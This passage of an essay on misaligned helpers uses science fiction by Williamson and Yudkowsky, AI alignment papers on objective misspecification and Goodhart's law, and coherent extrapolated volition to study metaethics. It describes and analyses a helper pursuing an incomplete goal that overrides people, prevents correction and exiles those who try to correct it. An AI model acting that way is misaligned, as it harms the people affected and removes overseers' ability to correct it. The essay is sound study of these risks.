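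Yudkowsky thinks even this is too optimistic. People who propose such lists usually want to give the machine ten moral statements without the emotions that tell a human listener how to apply them. He expects anyone that careless to build something that simply kills us. He admits that human minds don't really work by computing sums like this, but his argument only requires that we have many separate concerns and that the helper lacks some of them. His own proposal, to work from what people would want if they knew more, is meant to avoid relying on anybody's list.

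The argument so far doesn't explain why a helper would destroy the things it leaves out. Someone who doesn't care about opera won't protect opera houses, but usually won't close them either.

### What an omission costs

Suppose people have 100 units of resources to divide between comfort and freedom, and their well-being is the square root of comfort plus the square root of freedom, so each extra unit of either good adds less than the one before. The helper counts only comfort. The last column of the table shows the results if well-being is instead the product of the two square roots.

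| Comfort | Freedom | Helper's measure | Well-being, adding | Well-being, multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.2 | 12.6 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 50 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 | 30 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

People are best off when resources are split evenly between comfort and freedom, which gives a total well-being of about 14.1. If the helper spends everything on comfort, its own score rises from 7.1 to 10, but people's well-being falls from 14.1 to 10. The helper takes away freedom only because freedom uses resources that could provide more comfort.

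If people have only 10 units of comfort when the helper arrives, the first 40 units it moves from freedom to comfort make them better off. This is roughly Aurora's experience, since she was delighted before she was miserable. Moving the last 10 units does the most damage, because people gain only 0.5 from the added comfort and lose 3.2 from the lost freedom, but the helper still counts it as an improvement.

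The loss is much greater when there are more goods to leave out. With 100 equally important goods, an even split gives each of them one unit and a total well-being of 100. A helper that counts only one good will spend all 100 units on it. Well-being as the helper measures it rises from 1 to 10, while total well-being falls from 100 to 10. In general, a helper that counts k of n goods and divides everything evenly among them achieves a fraction √(k/n) of the best possible total. If Yudkowsky's 245 terms are treated as equally important, a helper that counts ten of them achieves about 20 per cent.

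These results depend on two assumptions:

- The goods compete for resources. If comfort cost no freedom, the helper could pursue it as far as it liked and leave freedom at 50.
- Returns diminish. If well-being were simply comfort plus freedom, with no square roots, every split would give 100 and it wouldn't matter that the helper ignored one of them.

The total is also fixed at 100, which may understate what a helper with advanced technology could do for us. If the helper doubled our resources and spent all 200 units on comfort, well-being would be 14.1 again, the same as with the even split we could have managed alone. With 100 goods, it would have to multiply our resources by a hundred to match an even split. A rich enough helper could therefore neglect many goods and still leave us better off than before, though much worse off than it could have made us.

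If well-being is the sum of many goods, small omissions do little harm. A helper that counts 90 of the 100 goods still achieves about 95 per cent of the best total. If well-being is the product of those goods, leaving out even one reduces it to zero, and no amount of extra wealth makes up for it. Human life is probably somewhere in between. We can trade some comfort for some freedom, but some goods seem to lose their value when others disappear. Sledge noticed this on Wing IV, where people were free to play games but found nothing worth playing for.

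### Goodhart's law

The helper might have had excellent evidence that comfort was the right thing to measure. Suppose it studied us before it arrived, when some people had far more resources than others but everyone split theirs evenly. Each person's well-being would then have been exactly twice their comfort score. That relationship would have broken down as soon as the helper began changing the split. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

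*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when this is bound to happen. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world and a robot pursues a goal that mentions only some of them. If the robot settles on a final state, it will have pushed every unmentioned feature down to its minimum. The person can end up arbitrarily badly off if pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one unmentioned feature can sink very low. The example with comfort and freedom is milder because having no freedom counts as zero. If locking people up made their lives actively bad, well-being would fall below 10.

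Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but the goal they give the system includes only revenue and engagement. The total across all four features improves at first but eventually drops, whichever two the designers choose.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) attributes the danger to "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". A brilliant robot with the wrong goal rearranges the world, whereas an untrained one just falls over. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent can be safe only if its goal contains an enormous amount of information about what people value. The goal has to cover a huge number of alternatives because any particular good outcome is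 likely to be out of reach.

The main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This is a strong assumption because human values have patterns. A helper that learned how much Aurora missed driving could have guessed that she would miss cooking. Marklund and colleagues also consider a world where similar outcomes have the same value. They argue that a helper would probably still need too much information, but they leave a fuller treatment for later work.

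They also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. Even with very little information about what people want, an agent can leave them better off than they started by pursuing some imperfect goal up to a point. In the table, a helper that found people with 10 units of comfort and stopped at 50 would have done them only good.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can work out in advance where pursuing an imperfect goal becomes harmful, and that we should therefore limit how far we push general-purpose AI. The comfort example supports their first point. Well-being peaks at an even split, but the helper's own measure keeps rising past it. To find the peak, the helper would have to know the value of freedom, which its measure leaves out.

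Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two ways round this. The helper could leave everything its goal doesn't mention exactly as it was, so that any gain in comfort would be a real gain. This is hard when nobody can list everything it should leave alone. Or people could keep revising the goal as they see the results. This guarantees improvement only if the helper doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't prevent them from making corrections. Williamson's humanoids add a second storey to Underhill's house while he is asleep in it, and exile the one man who tries to correct them.

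### Telling omission from other mistakes

The alien ruler's ban on sailing out of sight of land could come from any of several mistakes, and evidence that would correct one might not correct the others.

The ruler may falsely believe, for example, that one voyage in ten ends in drowning, when the real figure is one in ten thousand. Shipping records would correct this, and a ruler that wants us to live long, happy lives would welcome them.

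An alien species that wants our good may measure it badly. Suppose it cares about sailors' happiness but judges it by their pulse and mistakes excitement for fear. It could find the error by checking pulses against something independent, such as what sailors write in their diaries or whether they choose to go out again, as long as it didn't influence what they wrote or chose. Williamson's humanoids judge their success by whether people are happy, then operate on unhappy people to make them happy, so their results would look good however badly they ruled.

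The alien species may know what we value but misjudge how much we value it. For example, it might know that sailors value the open sea but give this too little weight compared with an extra year of life. The best evidence of the right weights is what people give up to get what they value, such as how much danger experienced sailors accept when they know the odds. Wrong weights can do surprisingly little harm. If the helper in the table counted freedom at half its true value, it would choose 80 units of comfort and 20 of freedom, and well-being would be 13.4 instead of 14.1.

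Leaving something out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, but it is harder to discover. More data about health and safety won't reveal that the ruler has forgotten about adventure. A result that the ruler's list can't explain might reveal it, such as retired sailors who score well on everything the ruler measures but still try to steal boats. The ruler would then have to ask them an open question and take the answer seriously. The humanoids had this kind of evidence when a man came to shoot Sledge, but they sent him for surgery.

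Correcting the other mistakes first can make an omission more harmful. Maier and colleagues distinguish a goal that designers have specified wrongly from the errors a machine makes because of limited data, limited capacity or imperfect training. Removing those errors would only help the machine pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Similarly, if a ruler leaves adventure out of its idea of our good, learning more about boats will probably make it better at finding the ones people have hidden.

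### Wouldn't an intelligent helper notice?

It seems odd that a species able to cross the galaxy and understand our bodies so well could fail to notice that people like being free. We would tell it repeatedly, and it could also learn this from our novels.

An advanced alien species would probably notice what humans value, but knowing that someone values a thing is different from valuing it yourself. An atheist can learn which foods a religion forbids, and predict how a believer will react to being served one, without feeling any reluctance to eat it. Williamson's humanoids understand people well enough to predict who will resist and to remove the particular memories behind the resistance. When Underhill tells one of them that it is choking the life out of humanity, it understands him and replies that others have said so too.

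Sledge and the humanoids had much the same evidence. Both saw a man risk his life to stop the humanoids, and both could see how people lived on Wing IV. Sledge was horrified and tried to change the Directive. The humanoids concluded that the Central needed better defences and prepared to move the whole population off the planet. Sledge already cared about people having something to live for, so learning that they had lost it gave him a reason to act. The humanoids treated the loss as a fact about human behaviour that was useful for planning.

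Yudkowsky makes a similar point about moral argument. When one person tells another that liberty matters, the words persuade because both people have human emotions, a shared background that we rarely notice. He doubts that the same words would have the same effect on a mind built without those emotions.

A helper that doesn't care about freedom also has a reason to refuse correction. In the table, going back to an even split would cut its score from 10 to 7.1, so by its own standard, restoring our freedom would harm us. A more intelligent helper would be better at preventing that correction.

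The objection does work against one kind of helper, an alien that aims at whatever is good for humans and pursues comfort only as its best guess at what that is. Learning about freedom would change what this alien does, much as a doctor changes a prescription on hearing about an allergy. A helper whose aim is comfort itself might describe its purpose in the same words, and the two could behave identically for years. But if people managed to show them what was missing, only the first would change what it does.

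Williamson's humanoids are an extreme case because Sledge built them around a single unchangeable rule. An alien species that evolved would probably have many values, and some might overlap with ours. In Butler's trilogy, Akin could appeal to a protection that the Oankali already valued for themselves, while Sledge had nothing similar to appeal to in the humanoids.

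## Can an alien species and ours disagree about what is good without either being mistaken?

Williamson's humanoids had an incomplete idea of what is good for humans. An alien species might understand exactly what humans value and still value something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) about this possibility, to illustrate some points in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. In the novella, humans meet two alien species on one expedition. The humans find the Babyeaters' treatment of their own children unbearable, then learn that the Superhappies feel the same way about how humans treat human children.

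### How eating children became good

A human research ship goes to look at a nova and finds a ship of crystalline creatures already there. The creatures are friendly and send over a huge archive as a greeting, from which the humans learn that the creatures eat their children. The young have full-sized brains in tiny bodies. They can talk, they run away, and they scream as the adults swallow them. Their brains are hard crystal and digest slowly, so a swallowed child probably goes on suffering for weeks.

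In the opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the ship's psychologist works out how this came about. The Babyeaters' ancestors had hundreds of offspring at a time. They began farming when they were about as clever as chimpanzees, and each tribe kept its young in a shared pen but couldn't grow enough food for them all. Each parent did best by adding more children to the pen, while the tribe did best if everyone thinned them out. Evolution doesn't usually favour restraint that benefits a group of non-relatives, because cheats do better. The Babyeaters solved this by punishing any parent who hid a child or went easy on its own, as human tribes punish traitors.

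As their societies grew more complex, honour, friendship and loyalty developed out of the same emotions. Their word for "good" literally means eating children, and their symbol for "wrong" also means mercy. They could now alter themselves to have one child at a time, but have chosen not to. They love the children, and they believe that overcoming this love makes eating them noble. They finished adopting the scientific method by killing everyone who rejected it, and have had no wars since.

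The Babyeaters then try to convert the humans with a long poem, which argues from what they take to be universal principles: eating most of your children speeds up evolution, a species that evolves faster will survive longer, and every species wants to survive. The ship's pilot asks whether they have ever tried having thousands of young instead of hundreds, which would speed up evolution even more. They could easily do it and never have. They were also eating their young millions of years before they had heard of evolution. So they are mistaken about why they eat their children, but refuting the poem wouldn't make them stop.

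In the same story, an experiment settles a dispute about physics. The ship's engineer notices that the Babyeaters' figure for one physical constant is ten orders of magnitude larger than the human figure. He tests it with the ship's drive and finds that the Babyeaters are right. Human physicists had published a false value to hide the fact that an ordinary ship can blow up a star. Both species would accept the result of this experiment, but nobody on board can think of one that would show a Babyeater that it was wrong to eat its children.

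### Humans as the well-meaning conquerors

Some of the crew want to invade at once, because the Babyeaters kill ten times their own adult population in children every year, and the children plainly don't agree to it. But the crew can't find a decent way to stop them. The psychologist warns that Babyeaters who were unable to eat their young would loathe themselves, and that if they came to share the human view, they would exterminate their own species, because they have no concept of forgiveness. The best plan the crew later comes up with is to alter the children's minds so that they never want to eat babies, sterilise the adults, and imprison any who resist, or kill most of them if prison is too expensive. The Babyeaters would see these humans as powerful aliens doing monstrous things in the belief that they were helping the children.

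The Superhappies arrive while the human crew are still arguing, and their technology is far more advanced than that of the other two species. A single biological system seems to carry both their genes and their thoughts, so sex has probably always been their way of talking, and they feel what others feel. Once they could, they removed bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble from their lives. Most of their crew collapse when they learn about the Babyeater children. Human suffering hurts them too, and they ask humanity to get rid of it.

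Akon, who commands the human ship, protests that humans chose to live this way. The Superhappies' negotiator, the Lady 3rd, replies that human children didn't. A child in pain has no theory about the value of pain and only wants it to stop. The humans had said almost the same thing about the Babyeaters' young. The cases aren't equally bad, since a broken finger heals and ninety-nine in a hundred Babyeater children die in agony. But the Superhappies object to adults who let children suffer when they could prevent it, which includes the humans.

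The novelist Peter Watts recommended the story in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* while Yudkowsky was still publishing it in instalments, so he was not judging its endings. He called the Babyeaters' civilisation "undeniably moral" and enjoyed how hard the crew find it to say why eating babies is wrong. In the comments, one reader argued that the Babyeaters are simply wrong and that the Superhappies overreact to mild suffering. Someone replied that "mild" depends on what a person is used to, since two bowls of rice a day would delight a starving man but be a hardship for Bill Gates. The first reader answered that suffering is as bad as it feels to the sufferer, however much it upsets an onlooker. That is reasonable, but it supports the Superhappies' position at least as much as ours, because a screaming child's suffering doesn't feel mild to the child.

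### The terms of the settlement

The Lady 3rd proposes that the three species combine their values and compensate one another for every change they demand.

| Species | Gives up | Takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eating conscious young; bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Young that flee, scream and object in simple words, but don't become conscious until after the hunt |
| Humans | Bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Having extra infants and eating most of them shortly before they would become conscious; a form of the Superhappies' mind-sharing sex, offered as a gift |
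| Superhappies | Their preference for simple pleasures | Having and eating extra infants in the same way; more complex pleasures, if the total doesn't fall much; art that humans like; a sense of humour, though they still won't lie |

The infant-eating is meant to compensate the Babyeaters, who will think better of the other two civilisations for it, and the art and jokes are meant to compensate us. Akon admits that the humans hadn't thought of compensating the Babyeaters at all. He also suspects that the Superhappies would have proposed the same terms if they had been the weaker side.

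However fair the terms are, nobody is free to refuse them. The Superhappies expect the Babyeaters to say no and intend to use force. They hope humans will be more reasonable, but the psychologist doubts that humans can refuse. When talks with the Babyeater ship fail, the Superhappies destroy it, although it never fired on anyone. In an ordinary bargain, each side can walk away if it thinks it would lose more than it would gain, but here the strongest party makes that judgment for everyone.

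The Superhappies could also have changed only themselves. The Lady 3rd says that if they ever met a species they couldn't repair, they would alter their own empathy so that its pain no longer hurt them, and keep only an urge to relieve it. A commenter on Watts's post asks why the Superhappies don't just learn to accept that some pain is part of human life. Presumably they would answer that the child would still be in pain. If they wanted only to stop hurting, editing themselves would be much easier, so their refusal is fairly good evidence that they sincerely want to help.

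### Two endings

In the version Yudkowsky called the Normal Ending, Akon accepts the Superhappies' terms. A quarter of his crew kill themselves when they learn what the terms are, and on Earth the proportion is probably higher. Many parents kill their children too. The humans hide this from the Superhappies, who would have tried to stop it. The Superhappies keep their side of the bargain and arrive in ships they have already redesigned to look beautiful to all three species. Akon steps into a capsule and pinches his arm one last time on the way up to their ship. The story ends with him living happily ever after.

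In the True Ending, the ship's Confessor shoots Akon with a stun gun. A Confessor guards the crew's sanity and must never take command. This one knows that Akon is sane, but stuns him because he would keep his word to the Superhappies. Ships travel through wormholes that depend on stars, so the crew return to the human colony of Huygens and blow up its sun, which cuts the aliens off from Earth. They give the colony less than four hours' warning, too little to evacuate even a tenth of its children. Its president demands nine hours, and her own Confessor stuns her. Fifteen billion people die, along with the crew. The pilot's last message to humanity is "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

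The crew could have saved Earth by blowing up the star where they met the aliens, killing only themselves. But that would also have cut the Superhappies off from the Babyeaters, whose children would have gone on dying. Destroying Huygens still lets the Superhappies reach the Babyeaters, so the colonists die partly for the sake of alien children. To rescue those children, the Superhappies will do to the Babyeaters what these humans would rather die than let them do to Earth.

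### The case for surrender and the case against

According to TV Tropes, Yudkowsky considers the ending of *Three Worlds Collide* that kills billions to be the good one. An anonymous essay on All The Tropes, *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, says that preferring the other ending, the Normal Ending, is one of the most common reactions to the story, but it gives no figures.

The essayist thinks Yudkowsky was warning against wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly and doing nothing else. People who would refuse that usually say they want friends, creative work and discoveries. The Superhappies have all of these, and they crossed space to look at the same nova as everyone else. John Stuart Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied, but the essayist replies that the choice here is between Socrates dissatisfied and Archimedes satisfied.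 Akon, too, expects transformed humans to keep art, stories and love. The infants they would eat would never be conscious, so eating them would be disgusting but would hurt nobody. The alternative, in the True Ending, is fifteen billion deaths.

Humans could refuse the Superhappies' changes without claiming that pain is good, because the Superhappies want to rewrite minds they have only just discovered. Their first greeting was a pornographic film in which tentacles pushed a baby back into its mother, because it hadn't occurred to them that childbirth could hurt. Their translations soon improve, but the Lady 3rd admits that they still don't understand why humans defend some kinds of pain. Embarrassment may be tied to conscience, and heartbreak to love, in ways they haven't noticed. If they removed too much, nobody would be left to miss it. The commenter who wondered about their empathy also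 asks how long the Superhappies will stay happy if they blend with every species they meet, and humans could ask the same about their own humanity.

These are strong reasons to refuse, or at least to ask for more time, but much weaker reasons to destroy Huygens. Its people never agreed to die for the human species, and the Confessor overrules them for a greater good just as the Superhappies would overrule Earth. People who favour surrender must also explain why huge numbers of humans who knew the terms preferred to die. Akon can't understand their choice because he thinks death changes a person more than any alien could, but his view doesn't show that theirs was confused.

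### Who is right about the children?

If moral realism is true, the three species give incompatible answers to the same question, so at least two of them are wrong about when adults may let children suffer. The Superhappies might be right, in which case humans who refuse to change are making a smaller version of the Babyeaters' mistake. Realism makes good sense of the Babyeaters' poem, because a truth about what is good would be worth arguing over.

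According to relativists, a moral claim is true or false only relative to some standard. Eating children is right by the Babyeaters' standard and wrong by ours, and ending human pain is right by the Superhappies'. Relativism need not lead to tolerance, though people often expect it to. One of the ship's officers starts to say that you can't impose human standards on aliens, but the rule against imposing your standards on others is itself a standard. The Superhappies don't hold it, so they do right by their own standard when they transform us by force.

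Relativists must also say whose standard counts as the species' own. A reader of *In Praise of Baby-Eating* remarked that the discussion had mostly been about the morality of the one per cent of Babyeaters who survive. The other ninety-nine per cent don't want their elders to eat them. Humans disagree among themselves too. In the story's future, human society has legalised rape, and Akon thinks anyone who objects must be a prude. The Confessor is five hundred years old, and his generation nearly overthrew the government over the legalisation. Most readers will side with the Confessor, so anyone who appeals to "human standards" has to specify which humans they mean.

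Yudkowsky himself holds a third view, which he set out in a series of essays in 2008. He thinks that when humans say "good", they refer to what human values pick out. This includes many things, such as life, happiness, freedom and fairness, weighed as we would weigh them after careful thought. The Babyeaters' word refers to something else. In one of the essays, he imagines a species that cares only about sorting pebbles into correct heaps, where a heap is correct if it contains a prime number of pebbles. They can be right or wrong about a heap of 91, but they have no view about what is good. The Confessor similarly tells Akon that the aliens "are not asking the same question we are".

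On Yudkowsky's view, the meaning of "good" is fixed by the values we have now, whereas on a simple relativism, a change in our values would change what is good relative to us. If the Superhappies made us all enjoy eating infants, we would be using the word "good" for something new, but eating infants would not become good. The view also implies that the Babyeaters needn't be mistaken about anything. They know what counts as baby-eating and we know something about what is good, but these are different subjects, so they aren't disagreeing with us.

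### Is it a disagreement at all?

That last consequence is hard to accept, and philosophers have a standard test for it. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the clear liquid in the rivers is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H2O. The inhabitants call this liquid "water". If one of them says that water is XYZ, she isn't contradicting our chemists, because she is talking about a different substance.

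Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons published a moral version of the Twin Earth thought experiment in 1991. Suppose that on Earth, a property related to the consequences of actions ultimately governs our use of "good". Moral Twin Earth is almost identical, but its people feel guilt more readily and sympathy less, and a property related to duties governs their use of "good". They use the word as we do, to decide how to live and to judge one another. If "good" worked like "water" and referred to whatever governs its use, a visitor from Moral Twin Earth who said that breaking a promise to save lives isn't good would be talking about a different property and not contradicting us. Horgan and Timmons think we would obviously take her to be disagreeing with us.

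They were arguing against the theory that moral words refer to whatever property regulates their use. But the example also threatens Yudkowsky's view, since he too holds that facts about the speakers determine what the word refers to. R. M. Hare had made a similar point in 1952 with a missionary among cannibals. The cannibals use a certain word to commend people, and they apply it to those who collect the most scalps. The missionary translates it as "good" because they use it to commend, and concludes that he and they disagree about who is good.

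Yudkowsky can reply that two people can fight over the last seat on a train without disagreeing about any fact. The conflict between humans, Babyeaters and Superhappies may likewise be only that they want incompatible things to happen to the same children. Janice Dowell (2016) has also argued that our intuitions about how to translate an imaginary language are poor evidence of what our own words mean.

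But the Babyeaters composed a poem to change human minds, and if Yudkowsky is right, they were confused to try. That may be believable of creatures whose word for "good" means eating children, and even more so of creatures that care only about heaps of pebbles. It is much less believable of the Superhappies. When the Lady 3rd asks why we let a hurt child go on hurting, Akon begins to wonder whether humanity took a wrong turn, and it would be strange to tell him that she had changed the subject. So the better an alien species understands and shares our concerns, the stronger Moral Twin Earth is as an objection to Yudkowsky's view, and a species that wants to help us will probably share many of them.

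Horgan and Timmons instead conclude that moral judgments are closer to commitments about how to act than to descriptions. If so, aliens can truly disagree with us about what to do even though neither side has any facts wrong. We could still call the Babyeaters mistaken, but we would be taking a side by doing so.

### Evolution and the realist

The novella explains the morality of both alien species by their biology, which is awkward for a realist. Charles Darwin suggested in 1871 that if humans lived like hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Sharon Street used similar reasoning to argue against realism in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006).

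Natural selection has strongly influenced what humans value. Street asks moral realists, who believe that moral truths exist independently of us, whether that influence had anything to do with those truths. If it didn't, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our values to match them. If it did, the realist presumably thinks our ancestors survived partly because they could detect moral truths. But there is a simpler explanation. Parents who felt they ought to look after their children left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct. The same sort of explanation works for the Babyeaters, who have the opposite feeling, and neither explanation requires moral truths.

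David Enoch (2010) replies by assuming that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection makes creatures value survival and whatever promotes it, so their values will be roughly right even if they never detect moral truths. But a Babyeater could argue the same way, assuming that the winnowing of children is good and observing that its ancestors' history had fortunately led it to value just that. Enoch can answer that his assumption is true and the Babyeater's is false. He may be right, but a third party who didn't already share human values would have no way to tell.

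Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) offer the realist another reply. They argue that natural selection can't easily explain the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as our own, since acting on it would usually leave us with fewer descendants, and they suggest that we reached it by reasoning. This would seem to favour the Superhappies, who will send tens of thousands of ships to help any child anywhere. But their universal sympathy probably comes from the way they have sex, so their belief looks very much like a product of evolution, even though it is the one that looks least like such a product in humans.

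Street's argument makes it difficult for a realist to claim that humans know the moral truths and the Babyeaters don't, though it doesn't prove that there are no such truths. Street concludes that what is valuable for a creature depends on the attitudes it starts with. Even then, a creature can be wrong about what its own values imply. Realism could become somewhat more plausible, however, if many species with unrelated histories arrived at the same values.

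### Would intelligent species converge?

The forum post *Alien Axiology* predicts that intelligent aliens would be cooperative. It compares cooperation to eyes, which have evolved independently more than a hundred times because almost every animal benefits from sensing light. Animals, it claims, become more cooperative as they grow more intelligent and spread into more environments. The post also argues from game theory that a species that dominates weaker ones invites stronger ones to treat it the same way, and that in an infinite universe there is always someone stronger. On this argument, any species clever enough to cross the galaxy should see the risk and refuse to abuse its power.

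In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, every species wants above all to survive, populations grow exponentially, and the galaxy's resources are finite, so species go to war. The post responds that species can learn to share limited resources, and that Liu's own plot ends with the two sides forced to cooperate because each can destroy the other. It adds that aliens that don't understand or care about game theory might start a war, but would keep losing to cleverer opponents.

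The prediction about cooperation has some force, but the evidence for it comes from one planet. Humans are the most intelligent species there, and we have driven many others to extinction. The post sets this aside because most of it was unintentional, but we also kill animals deliberately in slaughterhouses. The argument from game theory also works only if the stronger species finds out how we behaved and cares about it. Even then, the argument gives an alien a self-interested reason to leave us alone, which it can act on without thinking that we matter.

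Species can agree to cooperate and still disagree about what is good. All three species in Yudkowsky's story have empathy and a sense of fairness, and the Babyeaters and humans each decline to shoot first. The Babyeaters' practice of eating their children grew out of cooperation, as a rule for sharing food and punishing cheats. The Superhappies are so fair-minded that they would rewrite their own values along with ours. Akon complains that the three species have just enough in common to be horrible by each other's standards. If they had shared nothing, the humans would have seen the Babyeaters as something like a disease, and the Babyeaters wouldn't have written the humans a poem.

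Intelligent species would probably come to agree on some things, such as the laws of probability, the usefulness of keeping promises and the destructiveness of war. Knowing these things is useful for almost any purpose, including winnowing children, so agreeing on them is little evidence that two species share the same purposes. Whether humans would come to agree with one another if they knew more is a separate and perhaps easier question.

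### Is "evil by human lights" a weaker charge than "evil"?

For a realist, "evil by human lights" is a weaker charge, because it reports what humans think and humans could be wrong. To call the Superhappies evil without qualification, a realist would have to show that transforming people by force is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it, and probably also that the Superhappies are to blame for not seeing this. The humans hid the suicides from them, which is a partial excuse, but the Superhappies planned the use of force and have no excuse for it.

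For a relativist, things are only ever evil by somebody's standards, so "evil by human lights" is as strong as a charge of evil can be. On Yudkowsky's view, "by human lights" is redundant, just as it is redundant to add "by the lights of arithmetic" when saying that nine is not a prime number.

Gilbert Harman, a relativist, imagined beings from outer space who care nothing for human life (1975). He thought it would be odd to say that they ought not to hurt us, because "ought" implies that they have reasons to hold back, and nothing they care about gives them any. We could still see them as dreadful enemies and fight them. Harman also allowed that we can call someone evil without implying that they have such reasons. If he is right, we can call aliens evil even if they share none of our values, but we can't properly say that they shouldn't hurt us.

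So the weaker charge gives humans as much reason to resist as the stronger one. Someone who wants to keep human life as it is doesn't need to believe that this preference is objectively right. Without that belief, though, they lose the hope that a good enough argument would make the aliens see their error.

The weaker charge, that a plan is evil by human lights, may even work better against a sincere helper. If humans simply call the Superhappies' plan evil, the Superhappies can reply that it is kind by their own standards. But they can't deny that it is evil by human lights, and they have to take that into account because they care how their civilisation looks to us, which is why they offered to learn to joke. When Akon says that humans chose to keep their pain, the Lady 3rd answers, "That matters less to our values than to yours". Her answer leaves open that it matters to them somewhat,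 but Akon never asks how much.

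## Could an alien work out what we would want if we knew more?

When the Superhappies propose to abolish human pain, Akon appeals to what humans want now. The Superhappies could reply that humans have never lived without pain and don't know what they are refusing, so the wishes that matter are the ones we would have if we understood the choice. Yudkowsky proposed a similar idea, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in 2004, five years before he wrote the novella. He meant it as the goal for a superintelligent AI, but a powerful species that wanted to help us could use it too.

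### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He wrongly guesses box A and asks for it. A friend who knows the diamond is in box B won't help Fred much by handing him box A. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, but says his volition is for box B, because he would choose that box if he knew where the diamond was.

The friend could tell Fred about box B, open both boxes, move the diamond into box A when he isn't looking, or destroy box A with a flamethrower. All of these serve the same volition, but destroying box A takes away the choice that opening both boxes would leave to Fred. An alien that had correctly worked out our volition would still have to decide how to act on it.

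The boxes are an easy case, because Fred would agree as soon as he saw the diamond. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what his volition says about how to program one. Fred would need years of teaching to have a view, and he could turn into several different people along the way, each of whom would write a different program. Yudkowsky uses three rough measures for these difficulties:

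- Distance is how hard it would be to explain Fred's volition to Fred as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree. At a medium distance he would need a long education, after which the answer would seem obvious. At a long distance he would find the answer incomprehensible.
- Spread is how unpredictable the volition is. Fred might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, with no way to narrow it down.
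- Muddle is self-contradiction. If Fred wouldn't want a banana when he had one, and would complain when he didn't, his volition about bananas is muddled.

### The definition, clause by clause

CEV extends this idea from Fred to everyone alive. It starts from what we would wish "if we knew more", as in the box example, and "thought faster", which also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might prefer a simpler method after another week's thought.

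The definition also supposes that we "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve. He also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted Steve dead, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. More information might not have changed Fred's mind, since he may already know every relevant fact about Steve. But this clause also gives a helper much more room for error, because the helper has to judge which of his feelings Fred would disown.

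"Had grown up farther together" means the helper should predict what people would want after arguing with and influencing one another, rather than after each growing wise alone.

Our predicted wishes may still diverge, because humanity hasn't yet made some of the decisions they depend on. The helper should then keep the options open and wait. An overview on the forum LessWrong quotes Yudkowsky's clarification that "coherent" means the machine should act only where our wishes agree, and isn't a prediction that they will.

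Coherence also depends on how strong and clear a preference is, not just on how many people hold it. In Yudkowsky's example, a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10 per cent. He gives no formula, but a simple one shows how this could happen. If the majority's preference has a strength of 1, halved for muddle, and the minority's has a strength of 5, the majority scores 60 × 1 × ½ = 30 and the minority scores 10 × 5 = 50.

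The definition ends by applying the method to itself. People have some wishes they wouldn't want counted, so the helper should extrapolate "as we wish that extrapolated". It should also interpret the result as we would wish, which allows the process to rewrite or replace itself.

Even a coherent wish may be too distant to act on. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Preventing one outcome rules out far fewer futures than bringing about a particular one. If the prediction is wrong, people lose very little by having kept their cheesecakes.

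### Obsolete in two days

Yudkowsky expected his essay on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to stay current for about a month, then added that it had gone out of date in two days. He had confused two purposes CEV might serve.

CEV could be what Yudkowsky calls the initial dynamic, the first procedure a superintelligence runs. It would find out what humanity wants to have in charge, which might be a constitution, a different machine or no machine at all. Or CEV could run the world indefinitely, as what he calls a Nice Place to Live. He had written rules for weighing wishes that suit a world people have to share. In an initial dynamic, those rules could trap humanity in the programmers' first attempt, because if every change requires a compromise, so does getting rid of compromise. Yudkowsky decided that a strong enough agreement should be able to rewrite the procedure entirely. He moved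 the weighing rules to the Nice Place to Live, and would keep them in the initial dynamic only if they didn't cause this inertia.

The correction weakens the protection for minorities. The rules that let a determined 10 per cent block a lukewarm 60 per cent might not apply when humanity chooses its permanent arrangements. Yudkowsky admits that 80 per cent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He refuses to forbid this in advance, because he thinks programmers who decide the result themselves are taking over the world.

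### Testing a plan to end human pain

Suppose the Superhappies honestly apply the procedure, with the original weighing rules, to their plan to permanently abolish everyone's bodily pain. The table compares that plan with a smaller one, which offers relief to anyone dying in agony. The verdicts are guesses, since nobody can run the procedure.

| Step | Relief for the dying | No pain for anyone, ever |
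|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Passes | Passes if the aliens supply another warning of injury |
| Thought faster | Passes | In doubt, because better plans exist |
| More the people we wished we were | Passes, since few people wish they were crueller | Unclear, since some people wish to be tougher and others gentler |
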